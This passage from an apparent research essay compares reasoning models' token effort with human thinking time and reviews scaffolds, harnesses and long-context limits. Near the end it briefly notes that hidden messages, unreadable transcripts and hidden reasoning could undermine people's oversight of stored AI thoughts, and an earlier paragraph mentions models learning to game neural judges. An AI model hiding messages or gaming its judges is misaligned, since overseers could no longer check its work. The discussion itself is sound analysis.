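Some of the agreement could come from reading. Longer problems take people longer to read and may also give a model more to write about. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, measured how much this matters. He gave 120 people the beginning and end of very short stories and asked which of two events better explained what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act.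 Did Alec jump up in front of everyone, or did his phone ring during a performance? (It was the phone.)

Story length correlated at 0.67 with how long people took. If a model's token count correlated at 0.6 with story length, length alone would produce a correlation of about 0.4 between token count and human time. When Arthur controlled for length, correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 between token count and human time remained for the seven reasoning models he tested. The highest was for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

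Arthur chose this task because a story's form doesn't reveal how hard it is. A model could learn that syllogisms containing "some are not" tend to be hard and write more about them, without searching any harder for the answer. That shortcut doesn't work for the story about Alec's phone.

His result is weaker evidence that reasoning training produces the agreement. He also tested DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, asking it to think step by step. Its correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for R1, and with 160 stories that difference could easily be due to chance.

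Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, compared people and models on a task without correct answers. 1,854 people and six reasoning models judged the same pairs of invented social media posts, choosing which post in each pair was more likely to break a policy on hate speech. The choice is easy if only one post contains a racist slur, but if both contain the same slur, people have to consider something else, such as the topic or the replies. People took 31% longer over pairs with the same slur, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more.

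For single decisions, the correlation between a model's token count and a person's response time was only 0.15 to 0.19. A person's time on one decision depends on many things besides its difficulty, including how carefully they take surveys. When Davidson grouped the decisions by the kinds of language in the two posts, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. The 28 groups had nearly a thousand decisions each on average, so averaging cancelled out most of the individual variation. The agreement is therefore between a model and people on average, and token count is a poor guide to how long any particular person will take.

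A correlation also doesn't measure how much more effort the harder cases take. Cases with matching slurs were harder for both the model and people, but Qwen 3.5 9B wrote about four times as much on them, while people took less than a third longer.

### Three letters and a follow-up

The study by de Varda and colleagues drew three critical letters in the journal that published it, and they replied to each. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the exchange. Dujmović compared the argument to one about a bird and a car, which may behave alike in some respect but work in entirely different ways. De Varda and colleagues answered that they had not claimed a shared mechanism. They consider the correlation worth explaining, and one explanation is that any system that uses effort sensibly will put more into harder problems.

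The most detailed letter was *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, by Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026). They argued that if a model's tokens reflect thinking, more tokens should improve its answers and fewer should make them worse. They had GPT-OSS-120B solve six of the tasks at different effort settings, and in one condition they removed the written reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six tasks.

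This objection to the comparison of effort is weaker than it first appears, because time can reflect difficulty even where extra time doesn't improve the answer. Most adults get both 7 + 5 and 47 + 38 right even when hurried, but they still take longer over the second sum. The result does count against the idea that the written reasoning was necessary. If a model gets the same answers without it, the problems were probably easy enough to solve in a forward pass or two. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps would be a better test, because a model needs to write down intermediate results to do it.

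Vankov and colleagues suspect that the correlation arises because harder problems have longer solutions in the training data, so the model learned to write more about problems that look hard. Davidson replies that reinforcement learning also affects how long reasoning models' responses are, because it rewards whatever leads to correct answers. Both explanations could be partly right. R1-Zero's training included no worked examples of reasoning, but its base model had already been trained on many long solutions to hard problems.

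Vankov and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote about as much for sums with one-digit numbers as for sums with two-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit ones. Hu and Wang used a larger set of sums and compared easier and harder versions, such as sums of two numbers against sums of three, or sums with and without carrying. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. The two findings are compatible because Hu and Wang counted only the direction of each difference, not its size. Their 48 comparisons are also 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings, which barely changed what the models wrote.

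Carrying slows people down when a sum is written in digits, but not reliably when it is written in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern in its token counts. This finer match is more persuasive evidence of a resemblance, because it is hard to explain if the model simply writes more about anything that looks complicated. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B matched people less closely.

Hu and Wang mainly wanted to know whether the agreement with people depends on how much effort a user asks for. The correlations were almost the same at the low, medium and high settings. They conclude that a model learns in training how much to write about each kind of problem and doesn't decide this each time, much as a skilled worker follows a practised routine. But they had also noted that such a result would be uninformative if the setting didn't change how much the models wrote, and it mostly didn't. For arithmetic,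 the amount was practically the same at all three settings. The statistical tests were also inconclusive.

Distillation provides better evidence for their view. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment in which distilled models kept the form of the original reasoning, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied. If long solutions in the training data fully explained the agreement with human times, the distilled models should have kept more of it.

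### What happens when the thinker is stuck

People and reasoning models differ in how the length of an attempt relates to its success. On ARC puzzles, people who solve a given puzzle have typically worked on it longer than people who fail it, whereas reasoning models' failed attempts at the same puzzle are typically longer than their successful ones.

This makes sense if people often fail because they stop too early. Effort is unpleasant and time is valuable, so people who see no progress give up or guess. A model has no such reason to stop unless its training gives it one, and training that rewards only the final answer penalizes long and short failures equally. The model may therefore keep writing because it is stuck. Failed attempts at ARC puzzles also contain more hedging than successful ones of similar length, and failed attempts at relational problems contain more repetition.

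A long chain of thought can mean that a problem is hard for people too, or that the model is repeating steps without making progress. Correlations across problems can't distinguish these cases. To simulate human persistence, a model would have to reproduce when people give up as well as which problems they find hard.

### Written reasoning and thinking aloud

Psychologists have long studied how people solve problems by asking them to think aloud, and a reasoning model's chain of thought looks like the same kind of record. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, described in The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*, compares 171,485 chains of thought from 17 models with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud, on problems ranging from mathematics to medical and political dilemmas. The researchers looked for 28 components of thinking, such as combining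 simple ideas into more complex ones. On open-ended problems, models tended to work straight ahead one step at a time, while people more often thought in general terms and checked how their thinking was going.

The comparison uses only 54 human recordings, so it shows a general tendency better than it shows how people approach any one kind of problem. The recordings also leave out some thoughts, because talking is slower than thinking, and describing a thought can change it. A model writes its chain of thought in full, but training has shaped that text to produce correct answers rather than to describe a thought process.

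The third letter about the study by de Varda and colleagues, from Y. Hu, raised the related problem that a chain of thought may help a model write what comes next without faithfully recording how the model reached its answer. De Varda told MIT News that the text often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and he thinks the real computation probably doesn't happen in language at all. Other findings are consistent with this view. Arthur notes that reasoning in a mixture of languages can still help a model, and that on some tasks meaningless filler tokens can work in place of written steps.

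De Varda and colleagues replied that the text doesn't have to be faithful for its length to match human effort. They are right. A builder's invoice may misdescribe every task and still be longer for bigger jobs. But the reply applies only to the comparison of effort. Claiming that a model takes the same steps as a person requires knowing what steps the model took, and an unfaithful text can't show that.

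Davidson's experiment offers some evidence that model deliberation resembles human deliberation, but doesn't settle the question. People often compare two options on the most important factor first, and consider lesser factors only if that doesn't decide the choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning fits this strategy, because it mentioned replies and likes more often when both posts contained the same slur. However, Davidson could read only summaries of that reasoning, and a model may mention a factor that didn't influence its choice. A stronger test would vary the number of likes and check whether this changes the model's choice only when the slurs match.

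*Reason to Play* (2026) compared reasoning models with people learning to play games and found similarities to both the people's behaviour and their brain activity. But the match with brain activity came from how the models represented the current state of the game, not from their later planning or reasoning. It therefore doesn't show that the models deliberate as people do, since two chess players can see the same position and think about it differently.

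### People in a hurry

Time limits are another way to study the steps in human reasoning. In a 2005 experiment by Evans and Curtis-Holmes, people who had to judge syllogisms quickly relied more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether it followed. Researchers have found similar effects for conditional statements and the Wason selection task. The usual explanation is that hurried people fall back on System 1.

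A simpler explanation needs only one way of thinking. Perhaps people in a hurry take the same steps but make more errors at each. With time to think, a person might get each step of a four-step argument right 98% of the time, and the whole argument right 92% of the time. Under pressure, accuracy might fall to 85% at each step, which would give only 52% for the whole argument. It would then be reasonable for people to rely less on the argument and more on what they already believe.

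If people in a hurry take the same steps but make more mistakes, a time limit should reduce accuracy more on problems with more steps, and their wrong answers should often be ones that a single mistake would produce. If they instead abandon the steps, the number of steps should matter less when they hurry, and their wrong answers should mostly match what they already believe.

The difference affects how a language model should imitate a hurried person. A token limit forces the model to skip steps or compress them. If hurried people keep all their steps but make more mistakes, having the model write every step with occasional errors would imitate them better than cutting its reasoning short. The experiments with effort settings are therefore a poor substitute for putting people under time pressure, and those settings also had little effect.

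### When thinking makes things worse

Deliberation sometimes harms people's performance. For example, witnesses who describe a face in words may be worse at recognising it afterwards. If models deliberate like people, written reasoning should lower their performance on the same tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) tested this prediction on six tasks where psychologists had found that thinking or talking makes people perform worse.

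On three of the six tasks, reasoning hurt the models as well. One was learning an artificial grammar. People who see strings of letters generated by hidden rules can often tell whether a new string belongs with the others, but do worse when they try to work out the rules. On this task, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was up to 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. The other two tasks were recognising faces and learning to label items when the obvious rule has exceptions. In the labelling task, reasoning leads people to keep looking for a general rule when they would do better to memorise the exceptions.

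On the other three tasks, written reasoning left the models' performance unchanged or improved it. The tasks were noticing that statements contradict each other, judging physical situations such as how far a glass can tilt before it spills, and choosing between options with many features. The last result is the easiest to explain. People choosing between several flats with a dozen features each can't keep all of them in mind and may give too much weight to the few they think of, whereas a model has the whole list in its context window.

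Human experiments therefore predict where reasoning will hurt a model when the harm comes from the task itself, for instance because faces are hard to describe in words or because a search for rules misses the exceptions. They predict poorly when the harm comes from a limit that people have and models don't. Comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in their training as well as in how much they write.

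Shared errors are further evidence about outcomes. In Arthur's experiment, people chose the right explanation 82.5% of the time on stories that R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning about the stories rather than recalling memorised answers. This may be so, but the dataset's creators had selected stories that were hard for a language program, which can also select stories where the official answer is doubtful. People did no better than a coin toss on the stories R1 got wrong, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers.

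Models don't share some well-known human biases at all. Suppose a lamp goes dark if its bulb has burned out or its fuse has blown, and that each of these has happened with a probability of 30%, independently of the other. If the lamp is dark, the probability that the fuse has blown is

0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 59%

If you then learn that the bulb has burned out, that fully explains the darkness, so the probability of a blown fuse should drop back to 30%. Psychologists call this "explaining away", and people do too little of it. People also tend to treat independent causes as if one made the other more likely. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* found that most language models show neither bias.

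The models applied the stated rules more strictly, while people seemed to allow for unstated causes. That is often sensible in real life, where a power surge can destroy both bulb and fuse. Both groups may have been reasoning well, people about a realistic lamp and the models about the lamp in the question. Written reasoning made many of the models more robust when the researchers replaced familiar content with abstract content or added irrelevant text. This helps the models get the right answer but doesn't bring them closer to the human bias.

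### Reasoning before playing a person

Many people now use language models as stand-ins for other people, for example to predict what customers will choose or how someone will answer a survey. Whether it helps to let the model think first, as the real person may have done, depends on what the model is supposed to imitate.

Step-by-step reasoning can help models interpret evidence as people do. In tasks where a player chooses what to look at and then forms a belief, models that reason step by step change their minds in a much more human-like way than models that answer directly. But reasoning does little to make them look for information as people do. Similarly, in the potion game of Molinaro and colleagues, where players had to decide what to learn, reasoning hardly made the models more human-like. There are only so many sensible ways to interpret evidence a player already has, whereas what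 people look for depends on curiosity, boredom and habit.

Results on nudges are similarly mixed. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, more reasoning brought the strongest models' sensitivity to nudges down to about the human level, but the extra reasoning was expensive. Even at low effort, GPT-5 used roughly 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per step, which made a decision with a preselected option nearly 30 times as expensive as at its minimal setting. At medium effort, it was over 100 times as expensive.

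Gemini 2.5 Pro also cost about three times as much when an option was preselected as when none was. If the extra tokens went into examining the default, as the researchers suggest, the model reasoned longer in a situation where people usually think less, even if it made the same choice. The model might still help a company predict which products customers buy, but not how quickly they decide.

Reasoning can make a simulation worse if the model learned to reason through rewards for correct answers. Suppose a model is asked to answer the lily problem as an ordinary member of the public would. Longer reasoning makes it more confident that the answer is 47, and it then has to disregard that reasoning to give the common wrong answer, 24. As an extreme example of a model outperforming people, Vankov and colleagues mention that Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly in a memory test where most people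 manage about seven.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts people

The obvious remedy is to change the reward. Suppose we have a record of real conversations or survey answers. Let *c* be the text up to the point where a person replies, *y* what the person actually said, and *z* a chain of thought that the model writes before predicting the reply. We can score the chain of thought by

R(z) = log P(y | c, z) − log P(y | c)

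This is positive only if the reasoning made the real reply more probable than it would have been without reasoning. It doesn't matter whether the reply was correct, clever or polite.

Suppose the person said 24, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.30 without reasoning. If the model first recalls how often people halve the 48, the probability might rise to 0.55, which scores +0.61. If it solves the problem instead, the probability might fall to 0.01, which scores −3.4. Reinforcement learning then makes the first kind of reasoning more common, whereas a reward for correct answers would favour the second.

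A simpler approach is to have another language model judge how closely a generated reply resembles the real one. But a model can learn to get high scores from such a judge without becoming more like a person, and DeepSeek avoided neural judges of R1's reasoning because of the same problem. Scoring the probability that the model assigns to the person's actual words is much harder to exploit in this way.

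Nobody recorded what the person was thinking, so the chain of thought is a latent variable, meaning something that we don't observe but that helps to explain what we do. The probability of the reply is then an average over all the chains of thought that the model might have written:

P(y | c) = Σ P(z | c) × P(y | c, z)

There are too many possible chains to add up, so a common solution is to sample a few and maximise the average of log P(y | c, z). The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so this quantity is a lower bound on log P(y | c). Raising it therefore raises the minimum probability of the real reply.

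The bound has a consequence that matters for simulating people. Suppose that 55% of the public say 24 and 45% say 47. One model simulates individuals. In 55% of its attempts it thinks like someone who falls for the trap and gives 24 a probability of 99%, and in the rest it thinks like someone who doesn't and gives 47 a probability of 99%. Its answers match the public's almost perfectly. But it doesn't know which kind of person it is about to meet, so its reasoning points to the wrong answer about half the time, and its average score is

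0.505 × log 0.99 + 0.495 × log 0.01 ≈ −2.28

Another model reasons about the public from outside. It always concludes that 55% of people will say 24 and 45% will say 47, and it scores

0.55 × log 0.55 + 0.45 × log 0.45 ≈ −0.69

The second model does much better on the bound, although both models produce the same mixture of answers. Training on this bound therefore favours reasoning like a pollster over reasoning like a respondent. The chain of thought may predict people's answers very well without resembling their thinking at all.

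Two changes reduce this effect. The trainer can average the probabilities over many chains of thought before taking the logarithm, which lets the first model score nearly as well as the second. The text can also include more about the person, such as earlier answers, so that the model has some evidence of whose thinking to imitate. Even with these changes, the reward depends only on the reply, so if two ways of thinking lead to the same reply equally often, this training cannot teach the model which one the person used.

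## Programs built around the model: loops, critics, tools and memory

Dearnaley's second claim was that models would need scaffolding to simulate System 2 thinking over long periods, or would at least do it much more efficiently with scaffolding. Programmers were already building such scaffolds by the spring of 2023. In most of these scaffolds, an ordinary program runs between calls to the model and does some of what a person does when thinking slowly, such as keeping notes and checking the work.

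### Repairing a program in a loop

The core of a scaffold fits on a few lines:

```
notes = []
repeat at most T times:
    prompt = task + relevant notes
    reply  = model(prompt)
    action = parse(reply)
    result = run(action)
    if check(result): return result
    add action and result to notes
hand the task to a slower solver or a person
```

The controller is the program that runs these lines. The model does only one of them, the one that turns a prompt into a reply. The controller then parses the reply, picking out the part that ordinary software can use, and runs that part with a tool.

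Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, used a loop like this to repair faulty code. In one example, the code should return the *k*th smallest factor of a number *n*, or −1 if *n* has fewer than *k* factors. For *n* = 12 and *k* = 3 the answer is 3, because the factors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The faulty code counts factors as it finds them and stops when the count reaches *k*. Its last line then tests whether the count equals *k* + 1, which it never does, so the code always returns −1.

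The controller sends the model a description of the task and the faulty code. Suppose the model first drops the test in the last line, so that the code returns the latest factor found. The controller runs the new code on a set of test cases. The code is right for *n* = 12 and *k* = 3, but wrongly returns 4 for *n* = 4 and *k* = 4, although 4 has only three factors. The controller adds the failed code and this test case to the notes and calls the model again. This time the model restores the last line and changes *k* + 1 to *k*. All the tests pass, and the controller stops.

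Most uses of System 2 have a counterpart here. The notes hold intermediate results, the test cases check the work, and their results and the limit *T* determine when to stop. Only planning is missing, because the programmer fixed the order of the steps in advance. More ambitious scaffolds have the model break the goal into subtasks and store them in the notes.

The check in this example runs the code, so it gives the model new information. Many scaffolds instead prompt the model to check its own result. This can be used on any task, including those with no test cases, but it is only as reliable as the model's judgement.

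### Tree of Thoughts

In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). In May 2023, GPT-4 solved only 4% of a set of 100 fairly hard games when it wrote out its steps. About 60% of its attempts could no longer succeed after the first step. For example, if it began with 4 + 9 = 13, that left 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24, but it still continued.

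Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, put a search program around GPT-4 to get it out of such dead ends. They compared the model's token-by-token writing to System 1 and meant the search to serve as System 2. The program asked the model for several possible first steps. For the numbers left after each step, it asked the model three times whether reaching 24 was "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It kept the five most promising positions, asked for next steps from each, and repeated this until one number was left. GPT-4 solved 74% of the games this way, and 45% when the program kept only the best position at each step.

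Part of the gain comes from calling the model many more times. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search visited about 70 positions per game and called the model four times for each, or roughly 280 calls. A fairer comparison also gives the plain method many attempts. With 100 written-out attempts per game, GPT-4 solved 49% of the games at least once, so repetition accounts for a large part of the improvement, though not all of it. A majority vote among the 100 attempts solved just 9%, so repetition helps only if something outside the model picks out the right attempt.

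In small crosswords, the search filled in 60% of the words correctly, compared with less than 16% without it. When it couldn't go back and try another word, this fell to 20%. However, the model sometimes wrongly judged words to be impossible. GPT-4 took the rare word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda", and so could reject a correct grid. When the researchers stopped the search from abandoning positions that the model judged impossible, it came across three solutions it had missed before, but did worse overall.

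Yao and colleagues picked these puzzles because GPT-4 was bad at them. On ordinary questions, a simpler version of the search, in which the model wrote five strategies and then five solutions, raised accuracy only from 86% to 90% on GSM8K's school mathematics and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA's common-sense questions. The full search also depended heavily on the model it used. With GPT-3.5, it solved only 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles.

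Tree of Thoughts is now mostly of historical interest, because models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero have since learned through training to do some of this searching in the text they generate.

### Cognitive architectures and the failure of AutoGPT

Other designers wanted to build a whole mind rather than a better way to solve puzzles. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Seth Herd (2023) called GPT-4 a "better-than-human System 1" and listed what it lacked. Herd had spent about twenty years studying how the brain produces executive function, the control people have over their own thinking. People use it to divide a goal into parts, notice that an approach isn't working and return to a task after a distraction.

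In an ordinary chat, he pointed out, the user does this work: they have the goal, write a prompt, decide whether the reply is good enough and try again if it isn't. In a language model cognitive architecture, a program does these jobs by prompting the model. The architecture also adds an episodic memory, which stores text from earlier steps and pastes the passages most similar to the current situation back into the context window.

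Herd expected these parts to improve one another. For example, if an agent fails to order a hairbrush online, the controller can first ask the model which part of the task was difficult. If the website was the problem, the controller can look up earlier orders from similar websites. If the agent couldn't find a hairbrush, the controller can look for occasions when someone used another name for one.

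AutoGPT had rough versions of all these parts in 2023, and Herd thought its design surprisingly similar to the brain's, but he acknowledged that it had achieved little of real use. It often got stuck in loops or strayed from the task, which reminded him of patients with damage to the brain areas that support executive function. He thought the remedies were obvious, and suggested that the controller ask the model whether the recent past seemed repetitive and keep putting the main goal back into the prompt.

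These remedies have the same model do the work and judge it, which was probably AutoGPT's main problem. The model would build on a failed step it had judged successful, or repeat a successful one it had judged a failure. Either mistake is enough to explain much of the wandering and looping.

The effect of a weak critic is easy to calculate. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability *p*. A critic accepts every correct step and catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, and the model repeats a step until the critic accepts it. The probability that an accepted step is right is then

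p ÷ ( p + (1 − p)(1 − c) )

With *p* = 0.9 and no critic, a 50-step task succeeds about 0.5% of the time. A critic that catches half the errors raises this to only about 7%, while one that catches 99% raises it to about 95%. A model that judges its own work is probably closer to the weaker critic, because whatever caused an error may also keep the model from noticing it, as with "agend". Better models raise both *p* and *c*, so a loop that was useless with 2023 models may work well with later ones without changes to its code.

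### Checks from outside the model

If a model judges its own work poorly, one remedy is to have something else check it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher on automated planning, has long argued that language models can't plan reliably by themselves but can help a system that does. In his design, the model proposes a plan, and an external verifier, a program that encodes the rules of the problem, checks it. If the plan fails, the model gets the errors and tries again. As long as somebody has written the rules down correctly, the system never accepts a plan that breaks them. This guarantee is strong for tasks like moving crates around a warehouse, but nobody has a verifier for tasks like writing a business strategy or a eulogy.

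Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, built the dual-process theory into a program called SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI". It has fast solvers, which rely on past experience, and slow solvers, which reason about the problem in front of them. A metacognitive module, which monitors the program's own thinking, decides between them. A fast solver always goes first. The module checks the fast solver's answer, confidence and record on earlier problems, and accepts the answer if it is good enough. Otherwise the module may call a slow solver, if there is enough time and the likely improvement justifies using it.

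In one test, the fast solver was Plansformer, a small language model trained to write plans, and the slow solver was a conventional planning program. These are the averages for six kinds of planning problem, with 100 problems of each kind:

| System | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plansformer alone | 71% | 68% | 2.2 s |
| FastDownward alone | 76% | 76% | 17.1 s |
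| Plansformer, then FastDownward | 84% | 81% | 8.7 s |
| LPG alone | 100% | 46% | 0.7 s |
| Plansformer, then LPG | 100% | 76% | 2.4 s |

Combining the language model Plansformer with FastDownward, a careful planner that often ran out of time, gave higher accuracy than either achieved alone. When the planner was LPG, which accepts longer plans, adding Plansformer only made the plans shorter. LPG already solved every problem by itself, and although it was supposedly the slow solver, it needed less than a third of the time Plansformer took. Plansformer's rise from 71% to 100% with LPG therefore also reflects how good LPG is, and is weak evidence of how well a language model can deliberate with help.

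SOFAI behaved more like people in a different experiment, where it navigated grids with hidden penalties. It relied mainly on slow thinking at first and shifted to fast thinking after about 150 routes, much as people do when they learn a skill. It collected fewer penalties than either solver alone, although the slow solver found shorter routes and the fast one needed less time. The fast solver looked up which moves had worked well before and did not use a language model, so the experiment is evidence only about the architecture.

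The repair loop of Khandelwal and colleagues is a later version of SOFAI. Its fast solver is Granite 3.3 8B, a small IBM model with its reasoning mode switched off. Granite gets several attempts, with detailed feedback after each failure. If it still fails, a small version of R1 takes over. The system repaired 70% of faulty Python programs, compared with 37% for R1 alone. It also solved 42% of puzzles that required colouring 25 connected points so that no two neighbours matched, compared with 2% for R1.

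Granite in the loop received the test results after every attempt, while R1 on its own got no feedback. Repeated attempts with feedback usually give a model an advantage over an equally good one that gets a single attempt. The two models also differ in more than whether they reason, so the result does not show that a fast model in a good loop beats a reasoning model. The cleanest comparison in the study is between Granite alone and Granite in the loop, where more attempts always meant more solved problems, and the first five helped most.

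Extra information sometimes hurt performance. On the colouring puzzle, a memory containing only earlier problems and their solutions worked better than one that also included all the failed attempts and the feedback on them. R1 also did best on that puzzle when it took over without seeing what Granite had tried, but in debugging, seeing the earlier attempts helped it. Khandelwal and colleagues suspect that a failed repair is usually almost right and worth improving, whereas one wrong colour may mean redoing the whole puzzle.

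### Missing parts, stopgaps, or a weak core

People who built or studied these programs disagreed about why models needed them. Herd thought the programs supply parts that a mind needs and a language model lacks. In his view, human intelligence comes from several systems working together, and a larger model would still benefit from having the other systems. Fabiano and colleagues argue similarly for a separate metacognitive module, citing brain-imaging research that distinguishes metacognition from memory, perception and reasoning.

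Critics of scaffolding on LessWrong saw it as a stopgap. They compared it to older attempts to add logical rules to neural networks, which they thought had never worked well. They argued that a designer who doesn't know how to build an ability into a system adds a poorly fitting imitation of it instead. Training the whole system together should work better, because each part can adapt to the others. Human experts have many well-practised tricks and know when to use which, rather than following a fixed cycle of perceiving, thinking and acting.

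Another objection was that scaffolds can't make up for a weak model. GPT-3.5's poor results with Tree of Thoughts supported this objection, as did an experiment at Microsoft in which a model repeatedly rewrote the program around it. GPT-4 improved the program for a few rounds before progress stopped, while GPT-3.5 made it worse.

Which view is right depends on what the scaffold supplies. Planning, trying alternatives and rereading one's work are habits that a model can learn. R1-Zero gained far more from reinforcement learning than from having an outside program take a vote among its answers. The critics were largely right about this part of scaffolding. But a model can't learn from training whether a program it has just written passes tests that it can't run. People can't know this without running the tests either, so needing such tools is hardly a sign that a model lacks System 2.

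Memory is harder to classify. The context window serves as memory until it fills up, but a recent comparison of scaffolds shows that whether the model can use it depends on the surrounding software.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scores players by how few actions they need compared with people. In September 2026 it published the results of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, in two different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost at each setting for how much the model should reason:

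| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
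| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

ARC Prize's summary compares the best score in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these scores come from different effort settings. The gap is about 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 points at the high setting.

Neither harness contains a planner or a critic. They differ in what the model keeps from one turn to the next. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It developed a shorthand for them, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and, when the conversation gets long, replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

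OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a July investigation into why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and added compaction, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much.

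OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own measurements on Astra also support it. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness. The model should have little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the benefit there probably comes from how the harness manages the rest of the conversation.

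This is odd evidence for scaffolding, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. A harness that keeps this reasoning preserves something the model learned to rely on, without adding to its abilities. Compaction does add something, because the context window would eventually fill up without it. ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately on Astra, so we can't say how much each contributed to the gain.

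ARC Prize treats only the Standard results as a like-for-like comparison between models from different companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter results show how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it, so comparing them with Standard results is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's Standard score of 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement due to the model.

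Software companies report even larger effects. Strands Agents says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its open-source harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The company is describing its own product, and the comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games. ARC Prize ranks models on games it doesn't publish, while developers can practise on the public ones.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. In 2023 people had to write such tools for the model. If models can now build their own, scaffold designers may mainly need to provide somewhere to run code and store files.

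### Necessary, or only cheaper

None of these comparisons shows that a scaffold is necessary, because none shows that the model can't do the task without one, however much computation it uses. In the Game of 24, more attempts raised GPT-4's score from 4% to 49% without any search, if we allow for a simple check of the answers. In the Standard harness, raising Astra's effort from low to maximum raised its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. Thinking harder on each turn evidently made up for some of what it had forgotten, and nobody knows how much more it could make up for with still more effort.

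There is better evidence that scaffolds can cut costs, though whether they do depends on the scaffold. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter cut Astra's bill by a third while raising its score. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. The savings come from not having to work out the same things repeatedly. Tree of Thoughts, by contrast, gets its results by working out many things that turn out to be useless. The extra work was worthwhile on the Game of 24, but hardly on StrategyQA, where generating at least ten pieces of text instead of one improved the score by a single percentage point.

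So Dearnaley's weaker claim holds for scaffolds that store a model's work and return it when needed. But such scaffolds don't necessarily make the model think like a person. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort performed excellently, using about half as many actions per level as the typical person who solved it, but this makes it a poor simulation of someone learning a new game.

Dearnaley also saw a safety advantage in keeping thoughts and memories outside the model, because people can read them and edit the long-term memories. A commenter on Herd's essay made the same point but warned that hidden messages, complexity and volume could make this difficult, and Herd expected the transcripts to become too long for people to read. The advantage disappears if people can't read the stored thoughts. For example, the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves for Astra is hidden even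 from ARC Prize.

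## How much of a long context a model can use

Dearnaley's third claim was that the need for scaffolding depends on how models behave at very long context lengths. A model working on a long task without outside notes has to keep the problem, everything it has looked up and its reasoning so far in its context window. Once the window is full, some of that has to be dropped. A larger window delays this, but it helps only if the model can use what is in it.

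### The window as a computer's memory

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, worked out how much a larger window adds in theory. Their transformer has a fixed number of weights and fixed precision. It may write as many tokens as it likes, but sees only the most recent ones. For inputs of length *n* and any window size *s(n)* that is at least *n*, they proved that

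WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that such a transformer can solve with a window proportional to *s(n)*, and the right side is the set that a Turing machine can solve with a tape length proportional to *s(n)*. The window's size therefore determines how much memory a computation has, but not how long it can run.

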